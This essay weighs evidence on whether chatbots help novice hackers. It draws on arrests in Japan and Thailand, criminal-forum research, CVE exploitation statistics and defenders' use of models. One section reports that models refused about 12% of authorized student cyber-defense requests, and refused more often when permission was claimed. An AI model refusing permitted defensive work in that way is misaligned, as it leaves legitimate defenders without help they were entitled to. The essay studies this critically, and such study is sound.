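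In February 2025 Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14, 15 and 16 for fraudulently taking out phone subscriptions with Rakuten Mobile. The arrests concerned only 105 subscriptions, but the Japan Times (2025) reports that, according to police, the boys obtained at least 2,500 in about six months and sold them for roughly ¥7.5 million in cryptocurrency. They logged in with other people's names and passwords, which they bought from someone on Telegram. Their computers held about 3.3 billion pairs of names and passwords. The 16-year-old led the work on a program that logged in and took out subscriptions automatically.

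Accounts of ChatGPT's part in this differ. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025), citing Japanese media, says the boys developed the program with ChatGPT. Automaton's *School students arrested in Japan for using ChatGPT* describes a home-made program and says ChatGPT made the scheme more efficient. Trend Micro similarly says the boys used AI to work faster and speed up processing. ChatGPT's role is much smaller in the last two accounts, because the boys would have had a working scheme without it.

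Rakuten's procedures were also weak. The communications ministry's guidance to the company, *通信の秘密の保護、漏えい報告書の提出及びコンプライアンス・リスク管理体制構築の徹底について(指導)* (総務省, 2025), explains that existing customers could add lines without showing identity papers. The group had login details for at least 7,002 lines belonging to 4,609 people. Because the boys had bought passwords and the checks were lenient, they didn't need much hacking skill, with or without a chatbot.

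The attack on Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafés, was much larger. Police allege that in January 2025 a boy from Osaka took about 7.25 million membership records with a program he had created using ChatGPT. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he had been programming since elementary school and had won an award in a cybersecurity competition. He told investigators that finding weaknesses in systems was fun. The attack forced the company to suspend parts of its app, but investigators had not confirmed any misuse of the records.

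In July 2026 police arrested a second suspect, aged 18, who denied some of the allegations. He had taught himself programming from about the third grade and had placed third in a cybersecurity competition, according to Jiji Press' *18-Year-Old Arrested over Cyberattack on Internet Cafe Operator*. The first boy had admitted the charges, but his juvenile court hearing was still under way.

Someone had also shared the program in a group chat, and the authorities suspected that others had joined in, including a boy then in the sixth grade. He was perhaps the only real beginner in the case, unless he too had been programming for years. If so, he was a traditional script kiddie. ChatGPT may have helped the boy from Osaka make the program, but the sixth-grader wouldn't have needed a chatbot to run it.

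The clearest account of what a chatbot contributed to an attack concerns Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. In November 2025 a 15-year-old allegedly cancelled more than 46,000 customers' subscriptions. Antoniuk reports in *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* that the teenager had taught himself programming and found the flaw by studying the service's network traffic. According to Hiru News, he told police that he wrote the cancellation program himself. It was slow, so he asked ChatGPT and finished it in a different programming language.

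Speeding up the program may have increased the damage, because the company noticed and tried to block him during the attack. It then had to close the service for more than a month to repair its systems and refund customers. But a beginner who couldn't find the flaw would have had no program for ChatGPT to speed up.

The police relayed the admissions in all three cases, and Japanese juvenile courts hold hearings in private, so the public may never learn how much the model contributed.

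### A fugitive who studied with chatbots

A case in Thailand fits the idea of a chatbot-trained hacker much better. On 18 July 2026, police in Phuket arrested a 26-year-old man who had left school after Grade 6. According to the police account in Khaosod English's *Grade 6-educated hacker tried to erase own arrest warrants, police say* (2026), he fled to the border with Myanmar after an alleged robbery and began studying hacking there with AI chatbots. He hoped to get into police systems and delete five warrants for his own arrest.

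That attempt failed, so he turned to commercial websites with weaker security. Police allege that in June he exploited flaws in a site that sold game and phone credit and obtained credit without paying. The site lost more than 200,000 baht, roughly $6,000. Police say he had also started offering hacking services.

If this account is right, someone with little education used chatbots to learn enough for a real attack. But years of schooling are a poor measure of computer skill, and his existing warrants included computer crimes. Those might have been online scams that took no technical ability, or he might have had some practice before he used a chatbot. It is also unclear how much he learned from chatbots rather than from videos, forums or trial and error. He has been charged, but no court has tested the account yet.

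OECD's *Thai Fugitive Uses AI Chatbots to Learn Hacking, Commits Cybercrimes*, an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, exaggerates the case. It says the fugitive used his new skills "to hack into police and company systems" and calls the AI's role pivotal. A count of AI-assisted break-ins based on entries like this would include one that, according to the police, never succeeded.

### Who gets caught

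The five cases differ most in what the suspects could do beforehand.

| Case | Earlier skill | What the model supplied | Harm | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayashi | No known programming experience | Material for a ransomware program | None reported | Convicted; suspended sentence |
| Rakuten Mobile | One boy led the programming | Efficiency, or part of the program | About 2,500 subscriptions, sold for ¥7.5 million | Admitted to police |
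| Kaikatsu Club | Years of programming; success in security contests | Help with writing the program | About 7.25 million records taken | First suspect's hearing under way in July 2026 |
| Bandai Channel | Self-taught programmer who found the flaw | A faster version of a working program | Over 46,000 subscriptions cancelled | Admitted to police |
| Thai fugitive | Little schooling; earlier computer-crime warrant | Lessons in hacking | Over 200,000 baht lost | Charged |

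The suspects in the two most disruptive attacks could already program, and the person with the least experience harmed nobody. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and four of them come from Japan, perhaps because police there are unusually ready to mention AI when they announce an arrest. Still, beginners may be more likely to get caught because they make more mistakes, so if chatbots had already made many beginners capable of attacks, more of them should have turned up in cases like these.

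But skilled attackers also make mistakes. The Kaikatsu suspect announced the attack in advance and reported on it live on social media. Cases also take a long time to surface. Police arrested Hayashi for the virus 14 months after he made it. The first Kaikatsu arrest came over ten months after the breach, and the main Bandai arrest came eight months after that attack. Most of these crimes therefore date from 2025 or earlier, when people mainly used chatbots. If beginners started using capable agents in the second half of 2026, many of the arrests would come in 2027.

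Suspects and police may also exaggerate the model's role. A suspect can seem less responsible by putting some of the blame on AI, and an arrest involving ChatGPT gets far more attention than one involving bought passwords. But police may miss AI use if nobody admits it and the conversations are gone.

### What companies can see

AI companies can look for misuse before anyone is arrested by examining what their customers typed. In August 2025 Anthropic described a person with little skill who had used Claude to develop ransomware and was selling it. This is closer to the feared outcome than Hayashi's case, since the person had customers. One seller could supply many buyers, who wouldn't need a chatbot.

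Anthropic was well placed to see what this person asked for and which answers they failed to understand. But a company that sees only conversations with its own model may not know what the customer did with other tools or whether the buyers managed to attack anyone. Judging skill from conversations is also difficult, because capable programmers now let models write a lot of their code too. Someone who asks a model to do everything may be unable to do it themselves, or may just be in a hurry.

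Amazon published an account of AI-assisted attacks on firewall devices in early 2026. A large cloud company like Amazon can observe attacks on many networks and sometimes examine the machines they came from, so it can say more than an AI company about targets and damage. But unless it recovers the attacker's conversations with the AI, it has to infer the use of AI from traces such as coding style. The logs that OALABS recovered from the attacker who breached 14 companies are unusually valuable because they contain both the instructions and the results.

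These companies also have an interest in how people read their reports. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre study of criminal forums, warns that case studies from the security industry are far from objective. Security firms have an incentive to present a few criminals' experiments as a major trend, and neither they nor the AI companies usually publish the underlying data.

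AI companies have more mixed incentives. A company that reports misuse shows that it is watching for it and that its model is powerful, but also admits that the model helped a criminal. The incidents are therefore probably real, but claims about their importance deserve more caution.

Many of the best-known misuse reports don't concern beginners. Hughes and colleagues discuss an Anthropic report on cyber-espionage groups that used the company's coding assistant to run widely available open-source tools on a larger scale. A rebuttal suggested that these efforts often failed. Even if they had all succeeded, the case would be evidence of what a model adds for professionals rather than beginners.

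### What criminals write on forums

Hughes and colleagues read what criminals write to one another, to avoid relying on striking cases. They searched CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for terms connected with AI. They found 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 others.

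They found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that it had lowered the skill barrier. Low-skilled members got little use from AI coding tools because they could already get ready-made scripts. Most of those who benefited could already program, and they used chatbots to check errors, look up commands and produce routine code, much as programmers in ordinary jobs do. The biggest changes came in businesses that were already highly automated, such as networks of fake social media accounts, search-engine fraud and some romance scams.

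This seems to contradict the trials, in which less skilled people seemed to gain more from AI than experts did, but the difference may come from what AI is compared with. A novice on a criminal forum can search the web, but can also copy a working script or pay for a finished service, which makes a chatbot that helps write a new program less attractive. An internet-only baseline may therefore be too low for people who are willing to buy from criminals. If so, a trial could correctly measure uplift over that baseline and still overstate marginal risk.

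The market for such services developed long before chatbots. Hughes and colleagues describe how criminals first sold tools that were difficult to use, then charged customers for help with them, and eventually sold the whole operation as a service, known as cybercrime-as-a-service. One group breaks in and sells the access, another rents out networks of infected computers, and the customer may need almost no technical skill. Much of the remaining work is administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money.

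In an earlier model of cybercrime by Anderson and colleagues, which the Cambridge researchers use, skill is only one type of obstacle. A criminal business must also find a way to grow, get past bottlenecks and avoid being stopped by defenders, and it eventually faces competition for victims or resources. If lack of skill is not what holds most beginners back, a chatbot that makes up for it may change little.

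The study's title names two scenarios for how far AI might change this market. In the more extreme one, the "stand-alone complex", one person could run a largely automated crime gang. The milder one, "vibercrime", is named after the practice of building software by describing it to a model. In that scenario, more beginners enter the market and sell poor products built on code they don't understand, but the market otherwise works as before. Someone with little skill who sells AI-written ransomware would fit the milder scenario.

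### Models sold to criminals

Some sellers on these forums advertise "dark AI", chatbots that supposedly answer any criminal request. If such chatbots could train beginners, the forums should contain many of their questions and success stories. Hughes and colleagues found many advertisements and requests for free access, but very little discussion of whether the products helped anyone. The number of threads about WormGPT, one of the best-known products, was always below 25.

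The products are also less independent than their advertisements suggest. In a 2023 study cited by Hughes and colleagues, Lin and colleagues found that 212 services offering access to models without their usual restrictions all relied on eight underlying services. Another study, of 160 forum threads, found little successful use of custom-made criminal models. Most of the forums' attention went to mainstream products.

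The Cambridge researchers also doubt that an unrestricted chatbot can replace a forum as a place to learn, because new members want friends and a place in the community as much as technical knowledge. This may well be true of people who join forums, but someone who only wants to delete an arrest warrant may be happy to study alone.

### Beginners who never post

A forum study can easily miss those solitary learners. Before chatbots, a beginner who got stuck often had to ask strangers for help, and the question stayed on record. Now the same person can ask a model in private. If chatbots worked very well, some beginners would no longer appear on the forums, and researchers would undercount successes. Such a study might have missed Hayashi and the Thai fugitive.

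Success is also hard to judge from what people write, because sellers have a reason to boast and a beginner who has just robbed a company has good reason to keep quiet. To find success stories, the researchers had a language model sort the threads, and it marked 106 as cases in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier. When the researchers read those threads, they found that almost all of them were in the wrong category, so they didn't use the model's numbers.

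The study's other counts are rough too. Its AI-related topics never contained more than 100 new threads a month, but the method that grouped threads into topics left many out. On one site's AI boards, it failed to assign 43.7% of threads to any topic.

The main sample ends in December 2025, so it mostly describes chatbots and early coding assistants. Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. Coding with AI had become more common, and mentions of Claude had risen rapidly, but the tools still mainly helped people who already had the skills. This is some evidence that better tools had not quickly turned forum beginners into capable attackers. But the data predate the most capable agents of late 2026, and an agent may be a much better alternative to ready-made scripts than a chatbot is.

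### Twice as many recorded flaws

The largest numbers in this debate are counts of software flaws. The CVE list grew by 48,196 entries in 2025, according to Cisco Talos. The total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, the French technology site Clubic reported, but the share that attackers exploit fell to 1.4% in the first half of that year.

This percentage comes from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, explains how the company calculates it:

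share exploited = flaws newly listed as exploited ÷ flaws newly published in the same period

In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited flaws. That was equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in those six months, which implies that about 35,000 were published. The share was about half its late 2023 peak of 2.7%. It fell in the latest six months even though the number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10%, because the number of published flaws rose by 45%.

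The percentage also doesn't measure the chance that a new flaw will be exploited. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so many of the exploited flaws counted in one period were published in an earlier one. In 2025, VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws, equal to about 1.8% of the flaws published that year. But by the end of that year, attackers had exploited only 422 of the flaws published in 2025, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*.

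### Why the totals don't settle the matter

An increase in recorded flaws doesn't imply more novice attackers, because many of the new entries come from companies and researchers who use AI to find flaws and report them to be fixed. Garrity identified 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for flaws in general.

A falling share doesn't rule out more novices either, because VulnCheck counts flaws, not attackers. In a hypothetical case, 20 attackers use each of 500 flaws. If beginners with chatbots raise that to 60 attackers per flaw, the number of attackers triples, but the number of exploited flaws stays at 500. This count is especially likely to miss beginners, because they tend to use flaws that others have already exploited.

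The timing of attacks doesn't identify the attackers either. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Beginners with better help could have contributed to this drop, but so could professionals using agents or defenders reporting attacks sooner. Over the same six months, about 200 flaws reached the list within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025. That number should have risen if many novices had been quickly exploiting newly published flaws that nobody else was using.

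Garrity concludes that AI has had a real but modest impact on exploitation so far, and that the abilities of the leading models have been overhyped. VulnCheck also has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells information about which flaws attackers use, and that information is more valuable if customers believe they can safely put off fixing most other flaws. The figures stop in June 2026, and Garrity warns that exploitation may catch up with the growth in published flaws.

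Public exploit code has also increased, but this may not help beginners much. VulnCheck counted more than 14,000 exploits for flaws published in 2025, and the number of flaws with exploit code in their first year rose 16.5% from a year earlier. AI-written code accounts for part of the increase, and much of it doesn't work or is fake. Experts can often recognise useless code quickly, but a beginner might waste hours on it. AI may therefore be making public exploit code harder for novices to use, even as chatbots make it easier to understand.

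Many attacks are never counted in these totals. The Rakuten teenagers used passwords they had bought, and the other attacks in the police cases seem to have used flaws in individual companies' online services, which don't usually get a CVE number. Hayashi didn't attack anyone. Probably none of the five cases changed VulnCheck's count, although one company lost more than a month of business in the attacks and another lost the records of about seven million customers.

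Counting attackers would be more informative, and decoy computers could help. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines and saw attackers use 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws against them. Researchers could use such machines to estimate how many separate attackers try each flaw and how often they make elementary mistakes. A rise in clumsy attempts would suggest that more beginners were trying, but researchers would still have to find out whether a chatbot had helped them.

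## What defenders gain, and what refusals cost them

Defenders and attackers need much of the same security knowledge, so they ask chatbots many of the same questions. Suppose the dental practice's administrator finds an unfamiliar script on the computer that holds the patient files and asks a chatbot what it does. The administrator needs the answer to decide whether to disconnect the machine and how to repair any damage. A novice attacker who had copied the script from a forum could ask the same question in the same words. Similarly, whoever trains the practice's receptionists needs realistic examples of the tricks callers will try.

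### Non-experts looking for attacks

The closest counterpart to the attack trials is an experiment in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), in which non-experts tried to recognise attacks. One group of 34 sorted emails into genuine messages and phishing (fraudulent messages designed to trick the reader), and another group of 24 looked for intrusions in records of network traffic. A few people did both tasks and are counted in both groups. Everyone judged half of their cases alone and half with a model, which was Llama 2 7B for the emails and GPT-4 for the network records.

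| | Alone | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails caught | 91% | 94% |
| Phishing alarms that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Intrusions caught | 59% | 75% |
| Intrusion alarms that were correct | 73% | 78% |

The email result is small but comes from a fairly well-designed study. The researchers randomly chose who started with the model, and people who had it did better at every point in the sequence, so practice doesn't explain the gain. Judging by these scores, though, people with the model wrongly flagged about three in ten genuine emails, which would be intolerable in an office where nearly all email is genuine.

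The improvement on intrusions is larger, but the evidence for it is weaker. This group always worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, as in Meta's trial. Each person also judged only two records with the model, and on average, one of them was an intrusion. That makes about 24 intrusions in all, so the rise from 59% to 75% means they caught roughly four more.

The model's advice also misled people. Across both tasks, it led participants to correct a wrong answer 28 times and to abandon a right one eight times. They ignored correct advice another 14 times. In the email task, they were more likely to follow advice that sounded definite. GPT-4 and Llama 2 are old models, and better ones would presumably give bad advice less often. On this evidence, a chatbot helps novice defenders somewhat, but the gain is about as modest and uncertain as it is for novice attackers.

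### What professional analysts asked

Much more is known about how defenders use models than about how much defenders improve as a result. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) describes how 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire used GPT-4 during real investigations between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts asked 3,090 questions, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied the results. About 31% of the questions concerned computer commands, usually what a command did, and 22% were requests to write or improve text such as incident reports. Another 11% concerned code. Only 4% were requests for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious (CSIRO, 2025).

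The analysts asked fewer than ten questions a day in the first months and more than 30 a day in early 2024. This suggests that some of them found the model useful, since busy people rarely keep using a tool that wastes their time. But the analysts had volunteered, 34 of the 45 used it only a little, and one person asked about 600 of the questions. Singh and colleagues didn't score the model's answers or check whether investigations became faster or more accurate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research in this area, makes the same point about the adoption figures.

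A smaller study by Kramer and colleagues, summarised in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), did look at the quality of the work. Eighteen analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Those that analysts and the model wrote together could take less effort and were easier to read. A firm like eSentire could go further by randomly choosing which alerts its analysts may discuss with a model, then comparing speed and mistakes.

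### Faults in AISI's own cloud

AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for faults in a test copy of its research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the models found several serious faults nobody had known about, and that AISI's engineers fixed them. One would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data through a sequence of five steps, which the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. A model found that sequence for less than £150, and model use for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

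This is stronger evidence of a benefit than the eSentire study, because AISI's systems were safer afterwards. But the exercise had no comparison team of human testers, so it doesn't show how much the models added to what skilled people would have found in the same two weeks.

The method that was cheapest to set up needed the most human time. AISI asked a coding agent to review the platform's source code, and the agent produced more serious-sounding reports than any other method. Many described faults that were minor, impossible to exploit or already dealt with elsewhere, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could sort them. A dental practice could afford the £1,000 but has nobody to sort the reports.

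### Refusals in a student competition

Defenders get none of these benefits when a model declines to answer. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines how often models refuse, using 2,390 requests from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where teams of students protect working computer systems from professional attackers. The requests therefore came from authorized defenders, often while they were under attack.

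The models refused 12.2% of the requests, or 291. This includes vague or evasive answers as well as outright refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Rates also varied widely by task:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
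| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues also listed 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload". The models refused 30.5% of requests containing one of these words and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The two groups contained different requests, and those with the listed words may have asked for riskier things, although the paper describes the groups as equivalent in meaning.

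The listed words also account for fewer refusals than the headline figure suggests. The published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained one and that these led to fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had some other cause. The researchers' analysis supports this, because they could predict refusals fairly well from the overall meaning of a request but only slightly better than chance from the listed words and claims of permission.

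Students who said they had permission, for example by mentioning the competition, were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). A comparison with reworded versions of the same requests suggests that the claim itself caused some of the difference. The models may have treated it as a warning sign, because attackers can make the same claim and a chatbot can't check it. Requests that combined a claim of permission with a listed word were refused 50% of the time, but the other rates imply that there were only about ten such requests.

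### How far to trust the 12.2%

Campbell and colleagues detected refusals with a program that searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals. Some of these phrases were warnings about possible harm, so the program could count a complete answer with a warning as a refusal. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50%. The researchers therefore call their refusal rates upper bounds.

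I don't think that follows. The program flagged only 12.2% of all answers, so a sample in which it flagged half must have contained far more flagged answers than usual. The published agreement figures imply that the researchers confirmed 65 of the 100 flagged answers and found five refusals among the 100 unflagged ones. If both sets of 100 are typical, the corrected total is:

0.65 × 291 + 0.05 × 2,099 ≈ 294 refusals

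This is 12.3% of all the requests, almost exactly the published rate, because the program missed about as many refusals as it counted by mistake. But five in 100 is a rough estimate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 18%.

It is harder to say how much the refusals hindered the students. They sent their requests under pressure, and some would have looked like attacks to anyone who didn't know about the competition. A professional might have explained the task better. The study also covered single requests, but a person who is refused can ask again, try another model or do the work by hand. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusals with its score, but the paper reports no link between the two.

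Refusals could matter more to a defender who relies on an agent. Suppose an agent needs ten requests to handle an incident, and the model has a 12.2% chance of refusing each one. If the refusals are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.878¹⁰, or about 73%. Real refusals tend to cluster on certain tasks, so many incidents would involve none and others several. If the model refuses partway through, the agent might leave a system half repaired.

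Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals favour attackers, who can choose models without safeguards while employers limit what defenders may use. This is probably true of skilled attackers, but it is less clear for beginners, because the criminals whom Hughes and colleagues studied mostly discussed mainstream products, which refuse their requests too. A refusal also hinders an expert defender less than it hinders a part-time administrator who doesn't know another way to get the answer.

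### Refusals since 2024

All three models in the study date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for the leading models of late 2026. Anthropic's publications about its Fable 5 model suggest that the problem has changed but not gone away. Anthropic says its safeguards should allow malware analysis, incident response and defensive configuration, which include the tasks that had the highest refusal rates in the student competition. But the company also deliberately blocks some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

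The safeguards trigger in about 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, according to SecurityBuzz's *Frontier AI Just Got a Kill Switch for Hackers*. An older model, Opus 4.8, then answers instead, so the defender may get weaker help rather than none. This figure can't be compared with the 12.2%, because it is a share of sessions rather than requests, includes justified blocks, and covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Most sessions probably have nothing to do with security, so the rate for security sessions could be higher. For example, it would be 25% if a tenth of sessions concerned security and accounted for half of the triggers.

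AI companies may become even more cautious. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (June 2026) reported that experts feared companies would remove abilities defenders rely on if they expected to be punished for models that can find flaws.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

A model that answers every question still helps only the defenders who can act on the answers. The clearest evidence comes from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave companies early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports them to the people who maintain each project.

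VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (November 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of 37,966 findings, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed. Over the preceding two months, the total had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number marked as fixed by 15.

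Dividing 217 by 37,966 makes the project look worse than it is, because most of the findings are candidates that no person has checked or reported. The figure of 217 also leaves out many repaired flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report, and that only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Both Anthropic, which sells the model, and VulnCheck have a commercial interest in how people read the numbers.

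Anthropic's broader count shows some progress since May, when Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first figures:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Some reports will never lead to a patch because they are wrong. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but Anthropic (2026) sent maintainers another 3,225 without that check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for every finding. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, assessed 25 of 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were minor.

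People have to do this checking, and there are too few of them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged that by October the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Models can also help with repairs. Walton's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) continued a mailing-list discussion in which the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of AI-assisted reports, but also maintainers who used AI tools to write fixes.

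These flaws are of little use to beginners while the details stay private. VulnCheck traced 442 published CVE entries to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two. Some serious flaws whose deadline has passed may become more useful to beginners, because Anthropic will publish them after giving the maintainers another 30 days.

### Who patches slowly

Anthropic's figure of 629 counts released patches and doesn't measure how many people have installed them. Organisations that control their own software and employ security staff can fix flaws fastest. Anthropic, for example, said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, is much slower to update. So are products that follow a faulty shared standard,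 because the standard has to change first. Small organisations like the dental practice often depend on a supplier to write the patch and a part-time administrator to install it.

Meanwhile, defenders are getting less time to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will normally give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 days for others, instead of 90. Anthropic argued that other people using AI models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for three months. The company will allow more time for software that is hard to update. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch comes out, instead of 45. In Cyentia's study, organisations took an average of 53 days or more to fix a flaw, so many would still be exposed when the details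 appeared.

Equal help for both sides can therefore have unequal effects. Suppose that, after a flaw becomes public, an attacker needs 20 days to prepare an attack and the dental practice needs 60 days to install the patch, which leaves the practice exposed for 40 days. A chatbot then halves the time each side spends understanding the problem and writing code. The attacker spent all 20 days on that work, and now needs ten. The practice spent only ten of its 60 days on it and the rest waiting for the supplier and the administrator, so it now needs 55 days and its exposure rises to 45 days.

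A hospital group with its own security team might need 12 days, including ten for analysis and testing. The chatbot cuts the total to seven, which keeps the group ahead of the attacker. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a chatbot could make well-staffed organisations safer while leaving small ones more exposed to the same beginner. For the dental practice, automatic updates would probably reduce the risk more than a better explanation of the flaw.

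## How the risk is weighed against the value to defenders

AI companies have to decide which security questions their models should answer, which means comparing the harm an answer could do with the protection it could provide. The formula for expected yearly harm is a useful place to start. Suppose 1,000 attackers make two attempts each, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $10,000 of damage:

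1,000 × 2 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $200,000

A chatbot then attracts half as many attackers again and raises the success rate to 1.5%:

1,500 × 2 × 0.015 × $10,000 = $450,000

The harm more than doubles, from $200,000 to $450,000. Either change alone would have added $100,000. The other $50,000 arises because the newcomers also benefit from the higher success rate. Detecting the rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.5% in a trial would take about 7,700 people per group.

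The example also assumes that the 500 newcomers are as skilled as everyone else. If they are beginners who succeed in 0.5% of attempts and cause $2,000 of damage per success, they add only $10,000 of damage a year. The existing attackers' improvement adds $100,000, so a company that worried only about beginners would overlook most of the new harm. But 50,000 such beginners would add $1 million. The added harm therefore depends heavily on how many people start attacking, which trials can't measure.

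### Estimates for nine kinds of attack

Murray and colleagues tried to replace invented figures like these with estimates. Each of their nine risk models combines a type of attacker, victim and method; for example, amateurs who trick companies by email. They first used past cases and crime data to describe attacks in which AI gives no real help. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular test tasks.

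To estimate the chance of success, the team divided each attack into stages and multiplied:

chance of success = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, if stage 1 worked) × P(stage 3, if stage 2 worked) × …

Nine of the 43 security experts the team approached made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave a best guess and a plausible range for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. They discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then estimated everything again. A simulation picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times produced a spread of possible yearly losses.

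This took too much expert time to repeat for all nine models, so the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if three quantities are each 70% lower, the total is about 97% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

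The other eight models rely on simulated experts alone, so they may understate the risk. But the human experts may have been too pessimistic, since nobody knows the true figures. A small chance of enormous losses raised the human panel's average above most of the outcomes in its own simulation. A company that wants to prevent disasters and one that wants to reduce losses in a typical year could therefore draw different conclusions from the same estimates.

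Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models, which is less striking given that the team excluded scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. It fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data.

Some of the results are bad for small victims. The amateur email scam had the largest increase of all with 2025 AI. In the ransomware models, AI led to more attackers and many more successful attacks against small companies, but the increases were much smaller for large companies.

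All nine models assume that attackers can use the AI without any safeguards, so they don't estimate how much harm refusals prevent. They are also somewhat out of date. The team's "current" AI could solve about half of one set of test tasks and an eighth of the other, but agents have since completed whole practice networks. The team estimated a considerably higher risk from an AI that could solve every task in both sets, and that estimate is probably a better guide to late 2026.

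### When attackers ignore a capable model

Murray and colleagues were partly responding to an objection by Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers who worked at Cisco. Their paper, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argued that a test of what a model can do covers only part of the risk, because it leaves out whether attackers will adopt the model and how much damage they could then do. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it saves them money, lets them attack many victims at once, needs little skill or helps them avoid detection.

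Their main example was phishing. Language models could write convincing fraudulent emails by the end of 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Difficulty writing the emails was apparently not what had limited phishing. Some scammers may not even want convincing emails, because an obviously suspicious message gets replies only from the most gullible people.

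Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three models as attackers' assistants by asking them 100 ordinary technical questions that didn't mention any bad purpose. The models answered at least 90% of them but got only 33% to 55% right. The researchers judged the risk moderate because such help sped up learning but didn't let complete novices carry out a whole attack. They also concluded that refusals couldn't prevent this misuse, since an honest administrator might ask many of the same questions.

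The researchers tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest. They said they would worry more if a freely available model without safety training became much more accurate. Their argument about adoption is still sound, and the forum study by Hughes and colleagues supports it.

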